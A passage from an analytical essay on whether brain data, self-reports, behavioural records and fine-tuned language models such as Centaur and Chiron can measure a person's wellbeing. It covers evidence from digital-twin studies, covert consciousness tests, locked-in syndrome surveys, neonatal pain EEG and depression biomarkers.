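The perfect instrument would predict the score less well than the second questionnaire, and its incremental value would be only 0.04. A researcher who judged inputs by their predictive accuracy might conclude that the instrument was hardly worth having.

Nobody knows the real proportions, but answering habits can't explain everything. Mothers' answers about their seven-year-olds weakly predicted how those children rated their lives as adults, even though the mothers and children filled in different forms many years apart. Self-reports also predict things other than questionnaire answers. Cantrell and colleagues describe work by Sivak and colleagues in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large population register did. The survey did better largely because it included a question about whether people intended to have children, a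 psychological fact that is easy to learn by asking.

Dadi and colleagues' results suggest another reason not to treat a questionnaire score as the truth. They tested how their models' predictions of neuroticism, fluid intelligence and age related to sleep, exercise, drinking and smoking. The predictions were often more clearly related to these habits than the original measures were. A model that predicts a questionnaire score poorly can therefore still carry useful information about a person. The evidence is weaker for smoking, because the models' inputs already included smoking habits.

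### A fairer contest between inputs

None of these large studies tested the kind of brain data that a hedonist would most want. Polygenic scores don't change during a person's life and the volume of the cerebellum changes too slowly, so neither can show whether the smoker feels better today than yesterday. A scan of resting activity records a few minutes in a scanner, not her response to a cigarette or a friend's visit. The studies are good evidence against using these measures to predict a lasting wellbeing score, but much weaker evidence that brain activity has nothing to add.

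A fairer study would repeatedly record participants' brain responses to things that matter to them. It would also collect equally good behavioural data, including sensor records, response times and questionnaires. Researchers would collect all the inputs from the same people before measuring the outcome they want to predict.

The target should share as little as possible with any of the inputs. Researchers could ask close friends how a participant is doing, record whether she later leaves her job or goes back to smoking, and collect brief ratings of her mood at random moments over the following months. These measures are imperfect because friends may be fooled by a cheerful manner, people sometimes leave good jobs, and mood ratings are still self-reports. But if brain data improved the prediction of all three, answering habits would be unlikely to explain the improvement.

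Researchers would then measure how much the brain data improves predictions made from all the other inputs. They should repeat the test after a change in participants' lives, such as a move or an illness, because finer detail may be most useful when old habits no longer apply. Suppose the other inputs have an R² of 0.30 and adding brain data would raise it to 0.31. A rough calculation suggests that the study would need about 2,200 people in its test group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gain. Repeated scans on that scale would be very expensive, and an improvement of 0.01 would hardly justify scanning every user.

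## Language models trained on human choices and self-reports

Language models can learn from records that most of the survey studies didn't use, such as essays, social-media posts and every choice someone made in an experiment. Researchers usually start with a model that has already learned much about people from ordinary text, then fine-tune it (train it further on narrower data). If words and choices contain enough information about a person, these models ought to be good at extracting it.

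### Predicting choices in experiments

In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced Centaur, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B fine-tuned to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Their training data, Psych-101, covers 160 experiments in which about 60,000 people made more than ten million choices. They wrote out each participant's session as text and trained the model to predict only the participant's responses. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and trained additional ones equal to 0.15% of the original number.

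The researchers held out a tenth of the participants for testing and scored each model by its average negative log-likelihood, for which lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, Llama without fine-tuning 0.58, and models that psychologists designed for particular experiments 0.56. Centaur therefore typically gave a probability of about 64% (*e*^−0.44) to the choice a person made, compared with 56% for Llama and 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

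The specialised models were at a disadvantage, though. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) explain in *Centaur*, an earlier version of the paper, that they fitted one set of parameters to all the training participants. A cautious person and a reckless one therefore had the same parameters, whereas Centaur could infer someone's tendencies from her earlier choices in the session.

Centaur also did well on experiments that differed from its training data. It still predicted choices better than competing models when the story in a familiar task changed from spaceships to magic carpets. When a task offered three options instead of two, Centaur scored 0.42 (lower is better), while the specialised model scored 0.98, only a little better than guessing (ln 3, or about 1.10). Centaur's predictions were less accurate for logical reasoning, where it typically gave people's answers a probability of about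 19%, compared with 15% for Llama.

One of the tasks, the two-step task, resembles the smoker's problem. Some people repeat whatever was rewarded before, rather like a habit, while others plan ahead using what they know about how the task works. When Binz and colleagues let Centaur generate whole sessions by itself, some sessions followed the first strategy, some the second and some a mixture, as people's sessions do. A model trained on choices can therefore reproduce how reliance on habit varies across a population, which could help an assistant estimate *h*, the share of the smoker's cigarettes that she lights from habit.

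### Similarity to brain activity

Fine-tuning Llama on human choices to produce Centaur made the model's internal activity more useful for predicting brain activity, even though the training included no brain scans. Binz and colleagues used fMRI recordings of 94 people who each made 300 choices in the two-step task. For each participant, they fitted a regression to predict activity in each brain region from the numbers Centaur computed before each choice and after each outcome. They then tested the regression on a part of the session not used for fitting. Centaur's internal activity predicted the recordings consistently better than Llama's, and much better than the variables of a traditional cognitive model.

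The benefit of fine-tuning almost disappeared in a task unlike the training data, which was to predict the brain activity of five people who had read 1,000 six-word sentences in a scanner. Fine-tuning improved the correlation between predicted and recorded activity by 0.007 (95% interval 0.0002 to 0.013), which Binz and colleagues call marginal.

If training on choices makes a model more like the brain, choices must contain some of the information in a scan. This weakens the case for scanning people only slightly, because the experiment tested whether choices help to predict scans, not whether scans help to predict choices or reports. A fair test of whether scans help would compare a model trained partly on scans with one trained on an equal amount of extra behavioural data, since more data of any kind might help. The similarity also does not reveal the brain's objective, as the networks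 trained on English prediction and German translation showed.

### Prediction without explanation

*Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is a step towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. Centaur does not specify any mechanisms for how people think, and it could probably learn to fit any data with some statistical regularity, including behaviour that no human would produce. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) says that Binz and colleagues treat the replication of behaviour as a sign that Centaur shares something with the mechanisms of human cognition. That inference is weak because different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, just as two smokers with identical records may follow different procedures.

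Binz and colleagues checked that Centaur fails at something people also find hard. In a game where participants had to predict another player's moves, Centaur predicted humans correctly 64% of the time and an artificial player 35% of the time. People showed a similar pattern. This shows that Centaur, as trained, doesn't predict all behaviour equally well, but it doesn't refute the objection that the same training method would have fitted very different behaviour just as well.

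A model that predicts people's choices without explaining them can still help researchers find an explanation. Binz and colleagues studied an experiment in which people chose between products rated by four experts of differing reliability. They used a language model, DeepSeek-R1, to describe the participants' strategy. In its description, people counted the positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. On a measure of fit for which lower is better, this rule scored 181.7 and Centaur scored 72.5. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and the rule didn't. In these cases, people had chosen the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A new rule that combined the number of positive ratings with the experts' reliability scored 71.7, which matched Centaur, and was easy to understand.

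Even so, neither Centaur nor the new rule shows which choices were good for the people who made them. Centaur estimates people's policies, so Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem applies to it. In addition, Psych-101 consists mostly of experiments on learning and decision-making, where the experimenters decided what counted as a reward. A model could predict every choice in these experiments without learning how much people's jobs or marriages matter to them.

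### From people in general to one person

Psych-101 contains little information about its participants, such as their ages or personalities, but an assistant needs a model of a particular user. Park and colleagues (2024) built models of individuals, sometimes called digital twins, by giving a language model transcripts of interviews with specific people. Ye, Huo and colleagues review this work in *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026). They report that rich personal context makes the imitation more plausible, but that general-purpose models still struggle to infer someone's distinctive values from her own statements and often fall back on stereotypes about her demographic group. A digital twin of the smoker might express a desire to quit because smokers in general do, rather than because of anything she said in her interview.

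Ye and colleagues, who work at Peking University, tried to correct these faults with a model called Chiron. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, on three objectives at once:

- Measurement: Chiron estimates a person's scores on psychological constructs, such as anxiety or loyalty, from her writing or her questionnaire answers.
- Individual prediction: it predicts answers that the researchers have removed from her record.
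- Population simulation: it generates answers for a whole group, whose averages and spread should match those in published experiments.

For measurement, the network turns a person's record into a long list of numbers, which we can think of as an arrow. Chiron subtracts the average arrow for all the people in training and compares what remains with a direction it has learned for each construct. If θ is the angle between them, the score is

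*s* = *a* cos θ + *b*

where *a* and *b* set the scale. The same arrow influences Chiron's predictions of the person's answers, so the researchers hoped that learning to measure traits would improve the predictions too. They trained the model to minimise the sum of its errors on the three objectives, giving eight times the weight to measurement errors.

### What Chiron learned about life satisfaction

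Chiron's 109 constructs come from established questionnaires and fall into five groups: personality and vocational interests (24), self-image and relationships (22), emotion and mental health (22), values and worldviews (23), and thinking and self-control (18). One construct is life satisfaction, defined as a judgement of how well one's life as a whole meets one's own standards. Another is wellbeing, which here means a cheerful and optimistic disposition. A desire theorist might be interested in life satisfaction and a hedonist in wellbeing, though neither would treat the construct as welfare itself.

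Of the 53,073 training records for measurement, 26,150 (49%) are synthetic. Some of these are simulated questionnaire answers, and the rest are first-person stories that a language model wrote to display more or less of a trait. Another language model compared pairs of stories and judged which showed more of the trait, and the researchers turned these judgements into scores. The remaining records come from real people. About 3,500 pair a person's writing with their own questionnaire scores, and about 23,400 are questionnaire answers.

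None of the human datasets that Ye and colleagues list for measurement includes a life-satisfaction scale, so Chiron learned to measure life satisfaction from simulated answers and invented stories. These reflect the scale's wording and a language model's predictions of what satisfied people write. The predictions may be accurate, but Ye and colleagues didn't compare Chiron's life-satisfaction scores with anyone's self-reports.

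They did make this comparison for nine other constructs: anger, anxiety, depression, empathic concern and the Big Five personality traits. Across five datasets, Chiron's scores had a mean correlation of 0.390 with people's self-reports. The general models (GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen without fine-tuning) had mean correlations between 0.320 and 0.353. A correlation of 0.390 accounts for about 15% of the variation in self-reports, compared with 10% to 12% for the general models.

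Chiron came first in seven of the 11 individual comparisons. Its highest correlation was for anxiety in texts from the Covid-19 pandemic (0.64), but GPT-6 Sol did equally well. For agreeableness, Chiron had the lowest correlation of the five models (0.25). The mean gives every dataset equal weight, although two of them contain fewer than 100 people and one contains 1,133. With 95 people, a correlation of about 0.3 has a standard error of roughly 0.09, so chance could explain much of the difference between models on the small datasets.

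Chiron had also trained on other people from all five datasets, while the general models had only a written definition of each construct. Some of its advantage may come from having learned how people in these studies tend to write and answer. An assistant's users would not usually belong to a study that the model had trained on.

Ye and colleagues see it as an advantage that Chiron's scores vary more between people than the general models' scores do. In one dataset of Reddit users, its personality scores had on average 57% of the spread of the self-reports, compared with 38% to 41% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude and DeepSeek. But squared error is lowest when the spread of the predictions, as a fraction of the spread of the self-reports, equals the correlation between the two. Chiron's mean correlation on these traits was about 0.28, so its scores should have had only about 28% of the spread. Suppose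 Chiron puts a user 0.57 standard deviations above average in neuroticism. On these figures the best guess is about 0.28, so Chiron exaggerates how unusual she is. The extra spread is useful for simulating a realistic crowd, but it can mislead an assistant about an individual.

### Predicting individual answers

Ye and colleagues tested predictions about individuals in 29 behavioural domains. Chiron predicted 50.4% of the withheld answers correctly, compared with 39.3% to 41.8% for GPT-6 Sol, Claude and DeepSeek. The table compares Chiron with whichever general model did best on each set of domains.

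| Test | Chiron | Best general model |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 domains | 0.504 | 0.418 |
| 25 domains in Chiron's prediction training | 0.522 | 0.425 |
| Four domains outside its prediction training | 0.391 | 0.370 |
| SAPA-2022 personality questionnaire (one of those four) | 0.343 | 0.340 |

The advantage shrinks from about ten percentage points to two on questionnaires that were not part of Chiron's prediction training. Three of these four questionnaires still supplied data for measurement. On SAPA-2022, the only one that supplied none, the advantage is 0.3 points, well within the margin of error. Chiron may have learned mainly how answers to particular questionnaires go together, rather than something about people that carries over to new questions.

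"Behaviour" also has a broad meaning here. In 23 of the 29 domains, the withheld items are answers to personality questionnaires or attitude surveys. In the other six, they are labels or answers attached to people's writing, such as a mental-health condition. Nobody observed whether these people bought something, kept a promise or gave up smoking. The result is therefore largely another case of self-reports predicting self-reports, where the same answering habits can affect both.

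One of Chiron's largest gains was on blogs, where it scored 0.887, compared with 0.682 for the best general model. The researchers used a language model to extract facts about each blogger's habits and write multiple-choice questions about them. Chiron trained on thousands of questions about bloggers written the same way, so it may have learned how the language model writes right and wrong answers as well as how bloggers live.

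These figures all come from Ye and colleagues themselves. They switched off the general models' ability to reason before answering, which may have lowered those models' scores. They compared Chiron only with other language models, so we can't tell whether it would beat an ordinary regression trained on the same questionnaires. We also can't tell from the averages how close 50.4% is to the best possible score, which depends on how consistently people answer the same question.

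To study how the constructs relate to Chiron's predictions, the researchers gave it records of hypothetical people and replaced disorganised habits with organised ones, step by step. Chiron's score for the person's conscientiousness rose from −0.33 to 0.89, and the rating it expected the person to give to a job keeping employee records rose from 2.26 to 4.35 out of 5. Across all 109 constructs, scores and predicted answers moved together almost perfectly. This makes Chiron's predictions easier to inspect, but it doesn't show that measuring constructs made them more accurate. To show that, the researchers would need to compare Chiron with a model trained on the same data without the measurement objective.

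### Groups are easier than individuals

Chiron was much more impressive at forecasting averages. Ye and colleagues gave it the materials from 15 experiments that it hadn't trained on and had it simulate all the participants. It got the direction of 38 of 42 effects right. For the 25 effects whose sizes they could compare, its estimates correlated at 0.873 with the human results, compared with 0.540 to 0.703 for the general models.

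The general models also got the direction of most effects right, but they greatly exaggerated the sizes because their simulated participants were too alike. Researchers often measure an effect by Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. If a message raises people's willingness to quit smoking by 0.5 points and their answers have a standard deviation of 1, *d* is 0.5. If a model predicts the same rise but its simulated smokers' answers have a standard deviation of 0.1, *d* is 5. The average error in *d* was 0.22 for Chiron and 3.9 for GPT-6 Sol.

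Chiron reduced the error by learning from virtual participants. Most published experiments report averages and spreads but not each person's answers, so Ye and colleagues took answers from other language models and edited them until the group's statistics matched the published ones. Chiron can learn from the edited answers how varied a group should be, but not which real person gave which answer, because the answers don't come from real people.

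The same difference between groups and individuals appeared in the market forecasts from brain scans. A campaign planner could use Chiron to choose between two anti-smoking messages, although Ye and colleagues recommend confirming such results with real people. Chiron is much less useful to an assistant choosing a message for one smoker, because the average leaves out individual variation, including her reasons for smoking. Chiron also treats her record as a single snapshot, so it can't distinguish a lasting trait from a bad week.

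### Life satisfaction across countries

*Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025) tested how well general-purpose language models could estimate each person's life satisfaction from World Values Survey answers given by 64,000 people in 64 countries. The models broadly reproduced the known links between life satisfaction and income, education, health and a sense of freedom, but they consistently predicted less accurately than traditional statistical models.

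The models also made differences between countries look smaller than they are. They made systematic errors for countries that produce little training text. They gave too much weight to education and democracy, which people often mention when discussing a good life but which are weak predictors of life satisfaction in the survey. They gave too little weight to income and perceived freedom, which are better predictors in poorer countries.

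These errors are a problem for the idea that an AI could find human values in language without further data. Wealthy people with good internet access write a disproportionate amount of the text about wellbeing. An assistant that relied on such a model might overestimate how satisfied a poor but well-educated user is, and offer her less help than she needs. Traditional models given the same kind of information did better, so the remedy here is more representative survey data, and nothing in the result suggests that brain scans would be needed.

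### Learning values with human-like concepts

A model might also learn a person's values faster if it grouped situations the way people do. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty, fairness and enjoyability. Other people judged how similar the actions were.

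Wynn and colleagues then gave simple learning agents similarity judgements from language models. They considered a language model's representation more human-like the more closely its similarity judgements matched people's. An agent made 1,000 choices among 25 of the actions and received the human rating of each action it chose, with some noise. It then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

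The agents judged an unfamiliar action by its similarity to familiar ones. In the simplest case in the paper, there are two familiar actions with ratings *y*₁ and *y*₂, measured from an average of zero. If both have similarity *g* to the new action and similarity *f* to each other, and every action has similarity 1 to itself, the predicted rating is

ŷ = *g*(*y*₁ + *y*₂) / (1 + *f*)

Suppose an agent has learned that stealing sweets rates −1 and stealing a bicycle −2, with *f* = 0.5. If it represents stealing a car as fairly similar to both (*g* = 0.6), it predicts −1.2 and will avoid it. If it represents stealing a car as nearly unrelated to the other two thefts (*g* = 0.1), it predicts −0.2 and may well try it.

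In the experiment, agents with more human-like similarities generally chose better among the unfamiliar actions. Across the language models, the correlation between human-likeness and the average rating of the chosen actions was 0.63 for morality, 0.53 for compassion, 0.41 for honesty and 0.23 for enjoyability. There was no significant benefit for judging how difficult an action is. During learning, agents with more human-like similarities earned higher average ratings for every quality, but they also took slightly more bad actions for morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty.

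A control test suggests that the human-like similarities contributed to the agents' performance. When Wynn and colleagues replaced them with similarities based on the length of each description, agents learning morality took about 594 bad actions out of 1,000, compared with 38 for agents using human similarities. The length-based agents did better only when the reward was description length.

This supports Steiner's and Wentworth's view that a model of what people value should use people's own concepts. Wynn and colleagues obtained those concepts from psychological data, by asking people to compare actions. Brain recordings might provide another measure of similarity, but to be worth using, they would have to improve on answers that people can give in a few seconds.

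The ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, and each was an average over 20 people. Wynn and colleagues suspect that difficulty failed to generalise because it depends on a person's own abilities. The same could be true of enjoyability, which matters more to welfare. They suggest testing whether alignment with one person's representation would help with qualities that vary between people. The smoker, for instance, might say that a cigarette with a friend is more like a conversation than like a cigarette alone, and an average over 20 people would not show that.

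## Patients whose behaviour does not show how they are

If an assistant misjudges why the smoker smokes, she can correct it. But someone with a severe brain injury may be awake and still do nothing when a doctor asks her to squeeze his hand, and a newborn can't tell anyone what a needle feels like. A model that relies on behaviour is most likely to fail people like these, and doctors have already tried using brain data to help them.

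### Following commands without moving

In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues scanned a 23-year-old woman who was still in a vegetative state five months after a traumatic brain injury. Patients in this state open their eyes and have sleep-wake cycles, but they show no awareness of their surroundings. As *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* recounts, the researchers asked her to imagine playing tennis and then walking through her home. The two tasks increased blood flow in different brain regions, much as they did in healthy volunteers.

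In *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024) looked for the same ability in 353 adults at six centres. Examiners checked at the bedside whether each patient obeyed spoken commands or spoke intelligibly. Within a week of that check, researchers asked the patients to do things such as imagine playing tennis or opening and closing a hand, while recording brain activity with fMRI in 215 patients and EEG in 260 (122 had both). Of the 241 patients who had shown no response to commands at the bedside, 60 (25%) responded on at least one brain test. They included 28 of the 140 patients in a coma or vegetative state.

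The tests also miss many people. They detected a response in only 43 of the 112 patients who could follow commands or speak at the bedside (38%). If the tests were just as likely to miss a covert response in unresponsive patients, and never gave a false positive, about two-thirds of the unresponsive patients (0.25/0.38) could respond covertly. Neither assumption is safe, since the unresponsive patients may have had different injuries and the two methods agreed hardly more often than by chance. The share of covert responders also ranged from 2% to 45% between centres, which used different tasks and recruited different kinds of patients.

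A negative result is therefore weak evidence that a patient is unconscious. *Can she hear me?* (Hawkins, 2026) describes a patient who failed a similar imagery test and later recovered enough to say that she had understood the task and tried to do it. Hawkins, a palliative-care specialist who advises the families of such patients, argues that doctors should presume that unresponsive patients are conscious and strongly consider pain relief for all of them, while weighing the risk that the drugs will make them less alert.

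Someone who imagines tennis on request must understand the request and keep her attention on it for minutes. She might be in pain, frightened, bored or content, and the scan would look the same. Covert responses help predict recovery. In one study Hawkins cites, unresponsive patients who had them were over four times as likely as the others to be able, a year later, to manage without a caregiver for at least eight hours a day. But a patient's family also wants to know whether she is suffering now, and covert responses don't show that.

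Researchers can ask a patient how she is by agreeing on a code with her, for example that imagining tennis means yes and imagining her home means no. According to Hawkins, this communication is often limited to yes-or-no questions, and patients tire quickly and their attention fluctuates. Much of the research has also focused on recovery of function rather than quality of life, so there is little evidence about how these patients feel. If a patient doesn't answer "Are you in pain?", she may be asleep or exhausted, or the scanner may have failed to detect her reply.

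Even a clear answer would be the patient's own report of her pain, given through a brain scanner. The scanner only has to distinguish two imagined activities, so nobody needs to know what pain looks like in her brain.

### What people with locked-in syndrome say

Locked-in syndrome, which usually follows damage to the brainstem, leaves people conscious but almost completely paralysed. Many of them communicate by blinking or moving their eyes. Many say they are happy, although their outward behaviour suggests a terrible life. *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation* reports that when Bruno and colleagues (2011) surveyed 65 people with the syndrome, 72% said they were happy and 82% were satisfied with their personal relationships. Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023), in *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, note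 that studies have found these patients' quality of life to be better than caregivers and relatives tend to assume.

Their answers also seem fairly stable. In another study, 39 patients rated their quality of life in 2007 and again in 2013, and nearly three-quarters of the ratings stayed the same or improved. Patients' level of disability in 2007 did not correlate with their ratings six years later. Both studies could include only people who had survived, could communicate and were willing to answer, so the unhappiest may be missing.

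It is also hard to judge these people's overall welfare from the survey by Bruno and colleagues. Only 21% spent most of the day on activities they considered important, and 40% were dissatisfied with their social participation. Although just 7% wished for euthanasia, 58% said they wouldn't want doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% of the respondents called themselves happy and also said they wouldn't want resuscitation (72 + 58 − 100). A hedonist might give more weight to the reported happiness, a desire theorist to the refusal of resuscitation, and an objective-list theorist to the lack of important activities.

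Observers had guessed that these people were miserable, and they found out they were wrong when the patients communicated by blinking in code, a behaviour the observers had to learn to read. A brain scan could have shown that the patients were conscious, but it wouldn't have corrected the guess, and someone might have taken it as proof that they were aware of a miserable life.

People also have to ask these patients the right questions, such as whether they are in pain. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 25 of 51 respondents said they were in pain, and most of those 25 hadn't told the clinical staff. An assistant that waited for complaints would have missed most of these cases.

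These results matter for unresponsive patients too, because relatives usually decide for them based on what they said or valued before the injury. Suppose the smoker once told her sister that she would rather die than be paralysed. That remark is evidence of what she wanted, and on some theories it should determine her treatment. It is much weaker evidence of how she would feel after several years of paralysis, since healthy people seem to be poor judges of such lives.

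### Pain in newborn babies

Doctors regularly prick babies' heels to take blood. To estimate how much this hurts, they combine the baby's facial expression, heart rate and blood oxygen into a score called the Premature Infant Pain Profile. A low score doesn't guarantee that the baby feels nothing. According to *Improving the treatment of infant pain*, information about an injury can reach a baby's cortex without any visible change in behaviour.

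Researchers have therefore looked for a sign of pain in the brain. As *Nociception and the neonatal brain* explains, EEG electrodes at the top of the scalp pick up a characteristic wave about half a second after a heel prick. The wave is larger when the stimulus is stronger, and it doesn't appear after sounds, sights or harmless touch. Hartley and colleagues turned it into a standard measure in 2017. They used a statistical method to break recordings from babies born at term into a few basic shapes, and took the shape associated with painful procedures as their template.

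To measure a new baby's response, researchers find how much of the template her recording contains. If *x*(*t*) is the recording at time *t* and *f*(*t*) is the template, the best-fitting weight is

*w* = Σ *x*(*t*)*f*(*t*) / Σ *f*(*t*)²

A recording with exactly the template's shape but twice its height has a weight of 2. Four independent studies of other babies then validated Hartley and colleagues' template. *Establishing a standardised approach for the measurement of neonatal noxious-evoked brain activity* describes a further test on recordings from hospitals in London and Exeter. One aim was to find out whether the weight is larger after a real heel prick than after a sham one that doesn't break the skin.

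This kind of validation compares the measure with what someone did to the baby. It can show that the template responds to injury, but not how much the baby suffers. Babies can't report that at the time, and they don't remember the event well enough to report it later. The link to felt pain depends on an analogy with adults, who say that such procedures hurt and whose brains respond in a similar network of regions. The trial protocol *Multicentre, randomised controlled trial to investigate the effects of parental touch* uses the template as an outcome but acknowledges that the template doesn't capture every aspect of the experience of pain.

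The lack of reports is a serious problem when measurements of the brain and the face conflict. Nurses often give babies sugar solution before a heel prick, and a review of 74 studies with more than 7,000 infants suggests that it works. But in a blinded randomised trial, sugar changed neither the brain's response to the prick nor the reflex that pulls the foot away. Sugar may calm a baby's face without reducing the pain, or it may make the pain less unpleasant in a way that the brain-activity template doesn't detect, as seemed to happen with the fMRI pain pattern when adults imagined heat as pleasant. With adults, researchers could settle this by asking how the pain felt.

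Other studies have found similar mismatches. *The relationship between nociceptive brain activity, spinal reflex withdrawal and behaviour* reports that mild pinprick-like stimuli didn't significantly raise the clinical pain scores of ten infants, although EEG can detect responses to such stimuli. An adult might say that such a stimulus felt sharp but didn't hurt. In *Nociceptive Cortical Activity Is Dissociated from Nociceptive Behavior in Newborn Human Infants*, a heel prick produced a clear brain response in only 33 of 49 babies. The other 16 may still have felt pain. The paper also reports that brain responses and behaviour did not match in babies under stress.

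The template can still improve babies' care. *Quantifying noxious-evoked baseline sensitivity in neonates to optimise analgesic trials* used EEG in studies of 92 newborns and found evidence that gentle brushing and paracetamol reduce the response to painful procedures. Doctors can reasonably act on this evidence, because both treatments are familiar and the alternative is to rely on facial expressions alone. They would have less reason to rely on the EEG response when judging a drug that might suppress it without relieving the pain.

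### Reading mood from electrodes

Adults with depression can usually describe how they feel, so researchers can compare their brain signals with their words. In *Mood variations decoded from multi-site intracranial human brain activity*, Sani, Yang and colleagues (2018) studied seven people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains to locate their seizures. Each person filled in about a dozen mood questionnaires over several days. An algorithm selected a few brain regions, compressed their signals into a small number of variables and related these to the person's answers. To test this decoder, the researchers left out one questionnaire at a time, trained the decoder on the rest and used it to predict the missing score.

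The decoders could predict mood in all seven people, and the most useful brain regions were in the limbic system, which earlier studies had linked to emotion. But a dozen questionnaires is very few. Mood and brain signals can both drift during a hospital stay, for instance when doctors change a patient's medication, and a decoder might be tracking this drift. A demanding test would be whether the decoder predicts mood better than repeating the person's previous answer does.

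A decoder trained this way can't reveal that someone's answers are wrong, because it learns to predict those answers. But it can estimate mood between questionnaires. Sani and colleagues want to use such estimates to control deep brain stimulation, a treatment in which implanted electrodes deliver current to a chosen part of the brain.

*Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders* describes how Scangos and colleagues (2021) tried to track a patient's depression through amygdala activity. The review reports that the signal accounted for 59% of the variation in the patient's own depression ratings and 65% of the variation in a clinician-rated score. These are close matches, but they come from one person, and the clinicians sometimes knew about the treatment.

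### A signal of recovery from depression

In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation* (2023), Alagapan, Choi and colleagues followed ten people whose depression hadn't responded to other treatments. Surgeons implanted electrodes to stimulate the subcallosal cingulate, a region deep in the front of the brain, and record its activity. After 24 weeks of stimulation, nine of the ten had improved by more than half on the Hamilton scale, on which a clinician rates symptoms after an interview. Patients also completed a depression questionnaire every week, but the researchers used the clinicians' ratings to train and test their brain signal of recovery.

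Usable recordings came from six patients. Five of them had recovered steadily, and the researchers trained a neural network to distinguish these patients' first four weeks from their last four. When they trained it on four of these patients and tested it on the fifth, it ranked a randomly chosen sick week above a randomly chosen recovered week about 87% of the time. They then reduced the differences it had found to a single number, which was high in illness and low in recovery. Over the whole 24 weeks, this number agreed with the clinicians' classification in more than 90% of weeks.

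Because all five patients were ill at the start and well at the end, the network might have learned how long the electrodes had been in place. Data from the sixth patient, which the researchers hadn't used for training, are evidence against this. That patient began the stimulation period with few symptoms and then relapsed, and the signal followed the same course. It crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, five weeks before the relapse appeared in the clinician's ratings. Over the 24 weeks it agreed with those ratings 75% of the time. If a five-week warning is typical, doctors could adjust treatment more than a month earlier, but one relapse isn't enough to show how often the signal would give a false alarm.

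In another patient, the signal indicated recovery well before the Hamilton score did. The individual items showed that anxiety had kept the total high while the core symptoms of depression hadn't changed, and the psychiatrist's notes were consistent with this. The brain signal may therefore have been the better measure of depression, though the researchers needed more detailed clinical ratings to justify that conclusion. The patient may still not have been doing well, since anxiety is unpleasant whether or not it counts as depression.

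When doctors raised the voltage, the signal moved towards recovery the following week, but the Hamilton scores didn't change consistently. The signal might show an improvement before an interview does, or it might partly reflect the stimulation itself. In the second case, a device that adjusted the stimulation until the signal looked healthy might not make the patient feel better.

Alagapan and colleagues also tested a cheaper measure, video of the weekly interviews. Facial movements, gaze and head position distinguished illness from recovery in each patient about as well as the brain signal did. The five patients came in nearly the same order whether ranked by the week the video indicated recovery or the week the brain signal did. The video method needed a separate model for each patient, while one brain-signal model worked for all five. The researchers didn't test whether adding the brain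 signal to the video improved predictions.

The result also needs replication. NINDS's *Researchers discover biomarker for tracking depression recovery*, an announcement by the US neurology institute, said the team was working to confirm the signal in a second group of patients, but no replication seems to have been published by October 2026. Other teams have reported different signals. In a trial with 26 patients, *Prefrontal–bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* found that slower rhythms in another region, and their coordination with the prefrontal cortex, predicted who would improve. Fleeting, Moraud and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 13th annual deep brain stimulation think tank*, report that activity at this site was also linked to depressive symptoms and tracked passing anxiety. These findings make it more plausible that brain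 recordings can help track depression, but they don't confirm the cingulate signal.

### Can a signal learned from reports be better than the reports?

Brain data are most valuable when someone can think but can't move, because they may be that person's only way to answer. Interpreting the data still depends on people who can communicate. Before testing patients, Bodien and colleagues' centres tried their methods on healthy volunteers, who can confirm that they followed the instructions, and detected a response in 70% to 100% of them. The mood decoders needed questionnaires or clinical interviews, and the infant template is linked to suffering through what adults say about similar injuries.

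A measure can nevertheless become more accurate than the reports that trained it. Suppose half the variation in a patient's mood ratings reflects her mood and half is chance, such as misreading a question. A single rating then has a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71, with her mood. If a decoder's output has a correlation of 0.6 with her ratings, and its errors are unrelated to the chance errors in them, its correlation with her mood is

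0.6 / 0.71 ≈ 0.85

The decoder tracks her mood better than any one rating does, because chance errors tend to cancel out over many training examples. But the average of three ratings made close together, if their errors were independent, would have a correlation of √0.75, or about 0.87, with her mood, and would not require surgery. The decoder is more useful when a patient can't keep answering questions, or when doctors need to notice a change between appointments.

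Errors in the same direction don't cancel out. Suppose a patient says she is fine on her worst days because she doesn't want to worry her family. A decoder trained only on her answers will learn to classify those days as fine. A signal learned from more candid patients might show that she is ill, if the same brain activity means the same thing in her as in them. Alagapan and colleagues' shared signal could in principle be used this way, but Sani and colleagues' individual decoders could not. If the signal contradicted her answers, her doctor would have to look for other evidence, such as whether she was sleeping, eating and seeing her friends, before deciding which to believe.

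## Deployed systems that infer wellbeing from what users do

A video app usually has no evidence of how its users are doing except what they watch, click and skip, and it uses that record to choose what they see next. Recommender systems have optimised signals like these for years, and chatbots have started to more recently, so researchers can check how the users fare.

### Two selves and one record of clicks

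Online platforms often assume that people like whatever they spend time on. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models how this assumption can fail. The platform in the model has its users' welfare as its only goal, so a profit motive can't explain its mistakes.

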